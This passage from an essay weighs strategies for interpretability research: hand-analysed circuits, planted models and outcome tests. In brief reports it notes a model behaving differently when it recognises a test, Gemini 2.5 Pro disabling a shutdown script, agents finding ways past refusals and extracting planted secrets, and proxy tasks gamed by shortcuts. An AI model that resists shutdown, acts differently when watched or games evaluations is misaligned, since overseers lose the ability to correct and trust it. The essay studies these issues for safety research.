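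Gao argues more broadly that fully understanding small models is a route to understanding larger ones. He thinks better measures of interpretability could lead to an "interpretable GPT-1", a fully understood version of OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018. Studying it would teach researchers a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2, and so on. So a method that cannot itself scale, such as weight-sparse training, could still be essential. Gao also expects this understanding to last longer than practical tricks, because people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it will stop working.

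A critic replying to Gao's essay argues that full human understanding is unattainable because the world is very detailed, AI systems inherit much of that detail, and no person can hold it all. Gao could settle for a weaker goal, that a person could answer any particular question about the model given enough time. But guaranteeing even one answer requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes it wrong, which again takes the full detail. The critic asks why the goal should still be called ambitious if approximate answers are enough, and adds that self-repair and heads that work against the right answer make even those hard to get in practice. The critic still wants most of this research to continue.

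The reply is less damaging to answer keys than to Gao's program, because a key can cover whether a head copies names without describing everything in the model. But the requirement to rule out hidden structure is the same one the indirect-object circuit failed to meet in its completeness test. A small, fully checked network is the best place to meet it, which is a reason to spend some human time on such networks even if nobody ever builds an interpretable GPT-1.

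### The case for testing outcomes instead

Published answers leak into training data. To avoid this, a benchmark builder can keep new analyses private, but then outside groups can't re-test them, and outside groups found most of the known problems with the indirect-object, Docstring and permutation analyses. One compromise is to have a second team try to refute each private analysis before anyone uses it for scoring, which would take more of people's time for every example.

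Better agents may also not need worked examples. *Circuit Oracle* uses off-the-shelf agents that follow the links in an attribution graph to answer a question about a model. Each new task requires a prompt and suitable tools, but no fine-tuning. On all three tasks tested, the agents did as well as or better than specialized methods that don't use the graph. The tasks were detecting whether a classifier relies on irrelevant features, extracting a secret from a model trained to keep it, and finding interventions that get a model past its refusals.

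These results weaken the case for using hand analyses as training material, since the agents succeeded without any. They do much less to weaken the case for testing against known answers. The secret-keeping task can be scored only because somebody planted the secret, and Minder and colleagues found that models trained on such narrow tasks are unusually easy to interpret. An agent's success at extracting secrets is also weak evidence that it can explain components correctly.

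An *outcome test* scores an explanation by what people can do with it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, makes the fullest case for such tests. The team wants each project to have a long-term aim, such as detecting hidden goals in future AI systems, and a *proxy task* that measures progress toward it on today's models. For hidden goals, the proxy task is to train a goal into a model and ask investigators who don't know the goal to find it. The team gives exploratory projects about two weeks to show promise and asks researchers to try the simplest methods first.

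The team bases its argument partly on its own experience. It spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately the features reconstructed the vectors. It later concluded that it had learned much more from practical tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built from these features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but mostly they did not.

The team's favorite success did not require finding a circuit. Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misbehavior, partly because the model recognized that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. They had derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down. Google DeepMind researchers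 read the model's written reasoning, guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and clarified the prompt. The model then always complied.

The second case also shows the limit of using outcome tests to grade explanations. The team solved the problem without looking inside the model, so an agent that passed a test this way would have shown nothing about its ability to explain a mechanism. Google DeepMind warns that researchers can optimize too hard for a proxy task, and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. It also acknowledges that some solutions to an earlier hidden-goal test amounted to an elaborate search through training documents the investigators had been given. An agent trained on outcomes would be rewarded for finding such shortcuts.

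Google DeepMind considers toy models, GPT-2 small and planted models too artificial to be good starting points, and holds projects on them to a higher standard. Most of the ground truth available today comes from such models. Google DeepMind still describes reverse-engineering as "one bet among several", and its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work the field should do. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that judging research by its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. Another answered that most progress comes from small improvements. The disagreement is largely about how soon the work has to produce results. Google DeepMind wants results within about ten years and gives extra weight to the next two to five, so someone who expects advanced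 AI much later has more reason to favor hand analysis.

### What one researcher-month could buy

The table compares four ways to spend one researcher-month, or about 20 working days. Only the rate of one simple sparse circuit per day comes from reported hours. The other yields are rough guesses based on the size of published projects.

| Use of the month | Likely yield | Main weakness | Best choice when |
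|---|---|---|---|
| New hand analysis | Up to 20 simple circuits in weight-sparse models, or perhaps one in an ordinary language model, with a real chance of none | Later tests may overturn it, and publication exposes the answers | The question is whether agents can recognize a mechanism nobody designed |
| Re-verifying old analyses | Checks of every component label in several published circuits | Adds no new mechanisms | A benchmark already depends on those circuits |
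| Building planted models | Dozens of networks with known answers, or thousands if compiled | Success may not carry over to ordinary models | Training or counting false positives needs many examples |
| Writing outcome tests | A few tasks that score themselves | Passing doesn't show that the explanation is true | People want a repair or a warning, whatever the method |

Re-verification looks like the best use of the first month. The doubtful value fetchers alone make up more than a quarter of the components in Haklay and colleagues' replication test. Correcting their labels makes every later score on the benchmark more accurate and requires no new method. Further checking soon becomes less useful, though, because only about a dozen circuits are worth re-verifying.

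A month of new hand analysis yields much more evidence in weight-sparse models than in ordinary ones. At one day each, a researcher could analyze 20 sparse circuits in that time. If an agent explained all 20 correctly, its error rate on circuits of that kind would be below about 15%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 circuits, all explained correctly, or 15 researcher-months of analysis. A large AI company could easily afford that, if circuits not picked for simplicity also took a day each. But the resulting error rate would apply only to small sparse models, and one more circuit in an ordinary language model would barely narrow the very wide confidence intervals for such models.

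Only planted models can supply as many examples as training needs without much labor, so a developer who wants to train agents now should probably start with them and keep hand analyses out of the reward. Natural circuits would then be reserved for testing whether the skill carries over, and a dozen with unpublished analyses would be more useful for that than a hundred that agents may have read about. Outcome tests become the better choice once agents produce repairs that people intend to use, because a failed repair is then the error that matters most.
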